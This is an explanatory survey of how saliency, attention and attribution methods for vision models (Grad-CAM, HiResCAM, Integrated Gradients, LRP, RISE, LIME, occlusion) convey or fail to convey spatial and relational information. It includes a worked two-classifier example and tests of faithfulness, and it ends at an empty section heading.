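# How saliency maps, attention maps and written explanations of vision models convey spatial and relational information

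## What does an explanation of a vision model have to convey?

A vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns something about it: a class name such as "dalmatian", a list of numbers for other software to use, or an answer in words. Instead of following hand-written rules, it uses millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right often enough. People cannot read the model's reasons directly from these weights. An explanation of a vision model is a picture, sentence or rule meant to help people understand why the model produced an output, or what some part of it has learned to detect. Developers use explanations to find errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training images, and doctors or other specialists use them to judge whether a model's decisions rest on sensible evidence.

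Much of the information in an image is in its layout. Spatial information is where something is, including its position, extent and shape. Relational information is how two or more things are arranged or compare, such as left of, on top of, inside or larger than. An explanation can convey spatial information but leave out relational information. For example, suppose two classifiers are given images of coloured squares on a plain background. Classifier F outputs yes if a green square is left of a blue square. Classifier G outputs yes if a green square and a blue square are both present, anywhere. Both output yes when the green square is on the left, but only F depends on the order. Highlighting the two squares would fit either classifier equally well.

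The example adapts one from *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019), which points out that highlighting two blocks does not show whether the model needed both blocks to be present or needed one to stand on the other. Rabold and colleagues trained a small network on the rule that F follows, and it reached 93.47% accuracy on validation images. It assigned probabilities of 89.83% and 94.18% to two images that satisfied the rule, and 0.28% to one that did not. G is an invented counterpart to F.

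### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a grid of pixels, usually with three colour values at each. A convolutional network, the dominant design for image tasks through the 2010s, processes this grid with filters, which are small windows of learned weights, say 3 × 3 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds up the products and typically sets negative totals to zero. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, gives the response at row $i$ and column $j$ as $\sigma((K * I)_{i,j} + b)$, where $K$ is the filter, $I$ the image, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the step that deals with negative totals. The responses form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

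Each layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of grids, and the next layer runs its own filters over that stack. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids by replacing each small neighbourhood with a single number. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, while deeper layers respond to parts of objects. Each cell of a deep grid depends on a large area of the image.

Convolutional classifiers typically end by averaging each grid into one number and computing the class scores from those averages, which discards position. Suppose the last layer had one feature for green squares and one for blue squares. The two averages would be enough to compute G, but they would not give the order that F needs. A network that computes F must either keep the grid to the end or have a feature that responds only when green is on the left, with a window that spans both squares. Rabold and colleagues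 kept the grid by leaving pooling out of their network, because they considered location information crucial for spatial relations.

The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches with sides of $P$ pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector called a patch token, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest model. The model adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector specific to its place in the sequence, because the later layers could not otherwise distinguish one ordering of the patches from another. The sequence also includes a class token that corresponds to no patch. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the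 smallest model. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. A final classifier takes the class token as input.

A convolutional filter always covers adjacent pixels, so it has neighbourhood built in. Transformers have almost none of this structure built in. Their position embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional position at the start of training, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. Drawing a map from the tokens is also complicated, because each token keeps its place in the grid up to the last layer, but by then its vector also holds information from elsewhere in the image.

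Both designs can learn from labelled photographs. They can also learn without labels, for example by matching two altered views of one picture or by filling in hidden patches. Training without labels produces a self-supervised image encoder, which outputs vectors for other programs to use.

A vision-language model takes images and text and usually answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a model with a simple design. A vision transformer encodes the image, one learned matrix converts its patch vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors, and the language model receives them in sequence with the words of the question. Later models keep this basic design. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025)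 describes a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token, plus a side channel that adds vectors from three levels of the image encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as trained on interleaved text, image and video tokens, with a position code that preserves two-dimensional coordinates.

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) list three possible sources of left-right information in these models, namely the content of the patches, the position code inside the image encoder, and the numbering and order of the visual tokens in the language model. They mirrored only the encoder's position code and left the pixels unchanged. In one model from each of three series, this edit reproduced the model's answer to a truly flipped image on 84.3–93.2% of left-right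 questions from the benchmark CV-Bench. Part of that figure reflects disruption alone, because the questions have two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes the answer produces the "flipped" one. Shifting the code by half the grid also changed most answers. Mirroring the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image, though in Qwen2.5-VL this was a weak test. These models therefore seem to get left and right largely from a code attached to each patch, which has no appearance of its own that a heatmap could highlight.

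### Four questions

An explanation of a single output may answer four questions: where the evidence is, what it is, how its parts are arranged, and whether the model used that arrangement. For F and the image with green on the left, the evidence is in two cells of the grid and consists of a green square to the left of a blue square. F used that arrangement, but G did not.

A heatmap directly answers only the first question. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) both criticise attribution methods for marking a region without identifying what the model detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of a bird species classifier whose heatmaps usually point to the head or upper body, whatever the species. The heatmaps look almost identical from one bird to the next,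 so a reader can only guess whether colour, texture, the shape of a body part or the relative position of the parts led to the decision. Rabold and colleagues add that highlighting an eye does not show whether it mattered that the eye was wide open, and that highlighting generally cannot show that something mattered because it was absent.

People often answer the arrangement question without noticing, because anyone who looks at two highlighted squares can see which one is on the left. But that information comes from the image, and it would be just as visible if the model had ignored it. To tell whether the model used the order, we need to know what it would output on other images. Swapping the squares answers this for F and G, since F then outputs no and G still outputs yes. Masking, which removes part of the image to see how the output changes, does not answer it here, because removing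 either square makes both F and G output no.

### Arrangement that is visible and unused

Real classifiers can come close to G. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents BagNet, a variant of a standard convolutional network that scores small local features and ignores their spatial order. With features 33 pixels wide, BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier can correctly label a photograph of a dog without using the fact that the dog's head is joined to its body.

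*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures how well 86 models use the arrangement of an object's parts. Its test pictures, made with an image generator, come in pairs built from the same 16 square patches, which depict one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. A model scores on a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and chance is below 2%. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 23.61%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to align images with text, scored 77.78%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 76.35% and 74.96% respectively. BagNet stayed near chance, which is evidence against the possibility that models solve the task from cues at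 the seams between patches.

A high score is good evidence that arrangement matters to a model, but a low score is harder to interpret because the pictures imitate paintings and a model may fail on the style. Doshi and colleagues also tested the mechanism by restricting attention in the middle layers of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer that scored 61.11%. Performance fell sharply when each patch could attend only to neighbours one or two patches away, but changed little when only those neighbours were blocked. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure whether a model uses the layout, so a user can't assume that it does just because it classifies well.

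The same caution applies to vision-language models, and the tests used on them also need careful interpretation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that randomly shuffling the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 before they reach the language model lowered scores on four standard benchmarks only slightly, and concludes that such models tend to treat an image as a "bag of tokens". However, the shuffle comes after the image encoder, when each token may already contain information about its original position. Cui and colleagues also point out that the same shuffling sharply lowers accuracy on a synthetic benchmark that offers no semantic shortcuts. The losses on the standard benchmarks may therefore be small because those benchmarks include questions that a model can answer without the layout.

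### The formats

Some of the formats below depend on features. A feature is a pattern that a network has learned to respond to, represented by a single unit or by a direction in its activations.

- A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that shows attributions, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one chosen output.
- An attention map is a heatmap of the weights with which a transformer's attention reads from each patch.
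- An activation map shows where in the image one feature is active.
- A synthetic picture of a feature is an image that an algorithm has optimised to activate it strongly, while example images are existing pictures that do so.
- A feature label is a word or phrase for what a feature responds to, such as "green square".
- A written rationale gives the reasons for a single decision in one or more sentences.
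- A logical rule states a condition over named parts and their relations: the output is yes if A is green, B is blue and A is left of B.

Some of these explanations cover one decision and others describe a feature across many images, and the two are easily confused. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that scores how much a human-named concept contributes to a class, does both. For one photograph of an ox that a network mistook for a dalmatian, it attributes more than half of the "dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted". To explain a class in general, it averages such contributions over 200 images. This average can be accurate even if the concept plays no part in the decision about a particular image. Conversely, the ox example reveals little about how the network recognises actual dalmatians. A network that computes F might contain a feature that people would label "green left of blue", but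 the label alone would not establish that this feature decided a particular output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose someone asks why G output yes and is told "because the green square is left of the blue one". This explanation is true of the image and sounds like a reason, but it is wrong about G. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. That paper is about language systems, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to vision-language tasks and warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer.

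Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here. They also argue that people's opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need one. Checking whether users perform better does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and perform well, even though the highlighting is unrelated to the model's reasoning.

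*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be faithful on every input, and they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail.

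They point out that the usual tests of heatmaps assume that each part of an input contributes to the output independently of the others. F and G both violate this assumption, because the green square contributes to a yes only if there is also a blue square. For F, the blue square must also be on the right.

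## What does a saliency map record, and what does it leave out?

Depending on the method, a score in a saliency map can be the sensitivity of the output to a small change in a pixel, the pixel's share of the output, or the effect of removing the pixel. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model and image.

### Sensitivity

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Each pixel value has one weight, and the size of that weight tells us how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

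$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $w$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to adjust a network's weights during training, computes it in a single pass. A colour pixel has three values, so it has three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value: $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colour channels.

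A small change to a bright pixel on this map would change the score a lot. The map does not show whether the score would rise or fall, because taking the absolute value removes the sign. The bright area also may not match the object's outline, since it might cover only the most distinctive part. Simonyan and colleagues therefore extended it with a colour-segmentation algorithm when they used their maps to locate objects. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations.

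Sensitivity can also be zero for an input that completely determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

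### Shares of the output

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the flat region by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual image $x$. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, so each attribution is a share of that difference. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images.

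The baseline affects what the map can show. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so a black object receives no attribution against a black baseline, even if the model recognised it by its blackness. Sundararajan and colleagues note that random noise would represent the absence of objects as well as a black image does, but they find that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

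Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family to satisfy a short list of axioms, one of which requires equal credit for inputs with interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements. Such proofs establish how to divide the credit if we accept the axioms, but they don't show that one number per pixel is enough to explain a decision. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they did not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

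Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output by a different route. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, give the basic rule:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ in the next layer through weight $w_{ij}$. It receives a share of $j$'s relevance in proportion to its contribution, $a_i w_{ij}$. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If they contribute 3 and −1, the total is 2 and they receive 1.5 and −0.5. The second neuron's relevance is negative because it lowered the output. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance values of all pixels add up to the model's output.

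Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because its rule depends on how each network is wired. This is a serious fault if the map is meant to explain what the network computes, but less clearly a fault if it is meant to describe the internal process, which may differ between the two networks.

### Grad-CAM and the coarse grid

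Gradient maps at the level of pixels are finely detailed, but they look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. This was one motive for Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute at the last convolutional layer instead. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, a grid of $Z$ cells, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$. The method first averages the gradient over the grid to get one weight per feature, and then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

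$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A cell scores high if the features active there raise the class score on average across the whole image. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want only evidence in favour of the class. Users normally rescale the map to between 0 and 1 for display, so the map for a low-scoring class can look as intense as the map for a high-scoring one.

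The map is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. A standard residual network reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map has 49 values for 50,176 pixels. (The older networks VGG and AlexNet, which Selvaraju and colleagues used, have a 14 × 14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide.) Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. This step produces the smooth contours of a Grad-CAM heatmap, which carry no information about the model.

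Rabold and colleagues used images of coloured squares in an 8 × 8 layout. If we enlarge these images to a width of 224 pixels, each square is 28 pixels wide, which is narrower than a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell. A green and a blue square side by side would then probably appear as a single blob. The blob would not mark the exact pixels that the network used, because each cell also draws on a larger area of the image than the 32 pixels under it.

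A coarse saliency map obscures the reasons for a classification as well as the outlines of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a map that locates the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. When they multiply the map by a pixel-level gradient map, the product highlights the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes.

### Highlights in places the model did not use

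Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it averages each feature's weights across locations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 in both a left cell and a right cell, and the final layer weights the left cell by 3 and the right cell by −1. The left cell adds 6 to the class score and the right cell subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives both cells a score of 2, so the map highlights the right cell even though it lowered the class score.

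Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and removed the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell before adding up the features:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives 6 and −2, the same two terms that went into the score. Draelos and Carin prove that the values always match the terms in the score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer and the method is applied at that convolutional layer. The proof is about cells of the last grid, so the method doesn't locate pixels any more finely than Grad-CAM does.

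Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps for many common networks. Standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map before the final layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. The two methods differ only if the layers after the grid treat some positions differently from others, which those layers must also do to use position. Grad-CAM is therefore least dependable for networks that could compute F from separate green and blue features. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover all of these networks either. For example, the network that Rabold and colleagues trained on F's rule has fully connected layers of 256 and 128 neurons after its convolutions, which is more layers than the proof allows.

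To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet and DenseNet without the averaging. Crowd workers judged 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet variant. For 18 of the 20 object classes, they picked Grad-CAM's map as focused on the object more often than HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects, scoring 31.8 out of 100 against 29.1. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible, but according to the proof they were less faithful to these networks, which apparently relied partly on backgrounds and on objects that tend to appear together. In chest scans, Draelos and Carin show Grad-CAM maps that highlight the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, where HiResCAM highlights the lung.

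### Effects of removal

Other methods change the image and leave the network unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $f(x)$ is the output for the whole image and $f(x_{\setminus R})$ the output with region $R$ covered, the occlusion score of $R$ is $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature of the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class more than covering the lettering did. Strong activity at a location therefore does not prove that the output depends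 on that location.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides many regions at once in random combinations. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output over the random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

In practice, the right-hand side is used to calculate the score by averaging $N$ masks, each weighted by the output it produced. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one framework, interprets the score the same way. Because the score is an average output and not a difference, an irrelevant pixel does not score zero. A pixel's score is meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map.

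Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a small grid, enlarge it with smooth interpolation and shift it by a random number of pixels. They don't hide pixels one by one because that would need far more masks and could change the classifier's output in odd ways. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, still recommends it for that reason. The survey also praises RISE maps as smooth and free of noise, but the smoothness comes largely from interpolating the masks, just as the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps comes from enlarging a coarse grid.

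LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) first cuts the image into segments, usually irregular patches of similar colour. As Rabold and colleagues describe it, the method then creates copies of the image with random segments switched off, runs the model $f$ on each copy $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which segments are on and $\pi_x(z)$ takes account of how far the copy is from the original image. A segment's score is its coefficient in $g$, an estimate of how much the output rises when the segment is present. All pixels of a segment share one score, so the segmentation decides in advance what shapes the map can contain. Petsiuk and colleagues criticise LIME on this ground, because the segments may not follow the regions that mattered. Rabold and colleagues replaced the irregular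 patches with a regular grid, which suits images made of squares.

### The same map for F and G

We can now compute maps for F, which outputs 1 if the green square is to the left of the blue square and 0 otherwise, and G, which outputs 1 if both squares are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the green square is on the left in the image, and masking a square replaces it with plain background. F and G both output 1 when both squares are visible, and 0 when either or both are masked.

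Masking either square takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each square a score of 1. That makes 2 in total for an output of 1, because each square gets full credit for something that needed both. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoid the double counting. They add the parts one at a time in every possible order and average what each part gains. If green comes first it gains nothing and blue then gains 1, and in the other order the gains are reversed. For the green square,

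$$\phi_{\text{green}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the blue square gets the same. The four outputs also determine the scores from RISE, if each part of the image is visible half the time and independently of the others, and from LIME, if all combinations count equally in the fit. These are the scores for F, and they are also the scores for G:

| Method | Green square | Blue square | Empty background |
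|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| RISE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| LIME | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The maps are identical because F and G agree on all four images. F and G disagree only when blue is on the left, and masking never produces such an image because it removes squares without moving them. Using more masks or a finer grid would therefore not make the maps differ.

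Shapley values do not show that both squares were necessary. A classifier that outputs yes for either square would also give 1/2 and 1/2, and so would one that adds half a point for each. Occlusion distinguishes these two classifiers, scoring each square 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second. LIME's linear model cannot represent the requirement for both squares. Its best fit predicts 0.75 for the intact image, 0.25 with one square masked and −0.25 with both masked, while the true outputs are 1, 0 and 0. One could also score the pair by taking the output for both squares, subtracting the output for each alone and adding the output for neither. The result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which correctly shows that the squares contribute jointly. This score is 1 for both F and G, so it does not distinguish them.

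This calculation assumes that the model treats the filling as empty background. A grey patch might instead count as an object, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a blank canvas may lead a classifier to output "balloon". The calculation also assumes that the masks hide whole squares, because two networks could react differently to half a square. F and G are ideal rules, whereas two trained networks would output probabilities and differ in many small ways, so their maps would not match exactly.

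Gradient-based methods need a further assumption about how the output varies between 0 and 1, because an output that jumps between them has no useful gradient. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the green and blue squares, from 0 for invisible to 1 for full colour, and let the output be $x_1 x_2$. This can stand for F or G as long as green stays on the left. The gradient at full strength is 1 for each square, and Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 to each. But a network might combine the squares differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, where Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ while Shapley values still give 1/2 to each. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. So a gradient-based map of a trained F could well differ from one of a trained G, but the difference might come only from how each network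 combines its evidence, and a reader could not recognise it as "left of".

### Values, absences and relations

Rabold and colleagues name three things that highlighting conveys only partly or not at all: the value of a feature, the relevance of something absent, and the relation between parts. F and G illustrate the third. The other two gaps have a similar cause. Each score is attached to a location and is usually computed by comparing what is there with nothing.

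Rabold and colleagues give the example of a wide-open eye in an image that a classifier has to sort by facial expression. Masking the eye compares an eye with no eye, but the relevant comparison is between an open eye and one with a tight lid.

People tend to fill this gap by looking at the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The maps helped by showing which regions to examine, but they could not establish the stereotype alone, since a face also shows age and expression. The supporting evidence came from the network's errors and its training data. The network tended to mistake female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and 78% of the training images of doctors showed men, while 93% of those of nurses showed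 women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

It is even harder for a saliency map to show that a classifier relies on the absence of something, because there is nothing to highlight. Rabold and colleagues imagine a system that classifies a person as not a terrorist because the person is holding a flower and not a weapon. In the world of squares, a classifier might output yes if there is a green square and no yellow one. If an image contains only a green square, masking that square changes the output, but masking an empty cell does not. The map therefore highlights only the green square, as it would for a classifier that ignored yellow.

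### What signed and contrastive maps add

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that only the simplest maps have these faults. Many methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and occlusion, produce negative scores. A contrastive map, which compares two outputs, can show which parts of the image favour each.

A signed saliency map can reveal that a classifier requires something to be absent, but only on an image that contains it. For example, a classifier that rejects yellow outputs 0 for an image with a green and a yellow square. Masking the yellow square raises the output to 1, so that square gets an occlusion score of −1. To discover the rule this way, someone has to have such an image and think to examine it. Standard Grad-CAM would discard the negative score, but Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight regions whose removal would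 make the model more confident in the class.

The signs of attributions can also show some of the structure inside a region. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them, whereas an unsigned map would have marked each lesion as one bright spot. They take this pattern to mean that the network focuses on the boundary.

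Saliency maps can show a feature's value, such as the colour red, when the model has a separate output for each value. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering model a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked for its colour. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A network that outputs only the name of an emotion has no separate outputs for "eye wide open" and "lid tight" to compare. Comparing classes can still help narrow down which feature might have mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues explain why a network detected a cow among several sheep, and their map for "cow" falls on the one black sheep. Colour is the most obvious explanation, but the animals in a photograph also differ in other ways.

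Signed relevance and contrasts between classes add almost no information about relations. Finzel and colleagues discuss teapots and vases that share parts such as a handle, a spout and painted flowers. Signed relevance can show that flowers count against "teapot", but not that the spout is to the right of the handle, the relation that separates right-facing teapots from vases in their example. Contrasting yes with no doesn't help for F either. If the score for no is one minus the score for yes, the difference between them is $2F - 1$, so every attribution doubles, as it does for G.

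The two classifiers' occlusion maps differ on a second image, with blue on the left. F outputs 0 whatever we mask, so its map is blank, while G's map still highlights both squares. But F and G also give different outputs on that image, so we can tell them apart without the maps.

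## How can one tell whether a saliency map is faithful?

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network used, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted pixels, compare the map with boxes that people drew around objects, or make artificial images in which they placed the evidence themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that existing measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. The same method can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

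### Scrambling the network

If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the first, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

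Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that picked out the tiger cat's stripes. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A crisp outline of a bird is therefore poor evidence that the network recognised the bird.

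The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird was still visible after several more steps. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can still be seen in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images, since its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.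 The test may be harder to pass on a photograph with a single central object, because there is little to highlight except that object's edges.

### Deleting what the map highlights

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised, removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the map found the important pixels, the output should fall quickly. Suppose the output is 1.0 for the whole image and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after we remove successive quarters. The trapezoid rule gives the area under this curve:

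$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1.0+0.6}{2}+\tfrac{0.6+0.2}{2}+\tfrac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\tfrac{0.1+0}{2}\right) = 0.35$$

In the deletion test, a lower area is better. A map that ranked the decisive quarter last might keep the output at 1.0 until the final step, giving an area of 0.875. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher area is better.

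Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that gives two squares 0.9 and 0.1 has the same deletion curve as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. *DeepFaith* (2025) separates metrics that use only the order from metrics that check the values themselves.

Deletion and insertion also detect different faults. In one example, F receives an image of 8 × 8 cells with the green square to the left of the blue one, and cells are removed or restored one at a time. A map that ranks green first and blue second has a deletion area of 0.008, because the output drops to 0 at the first step. A map that ranks green first and blue last, below all the empty background, has the same deletion area even though it missed half the evidence. Insertion detects this fault because F outputs yes only once both squares are back, so the insertion area is 0.977 for the first map and 0.008 for the second.

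Deletion and insertion remain standard tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to saliency maps of a vision-language model, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks the 14 × 14 patches of a vision transformer in steps of 5%. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank regions by importance. Its tests include removing the lowest-scoring regions first, which should preserve the model's accuracy for as long as possible. The paper also uses other metrics to check that its good results are not artefacts of what the method optimised. This check is sensible because a method trained to do well on a test will probably do well on it whether or not its maps have become more faithful.

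### Images unlike anything in training

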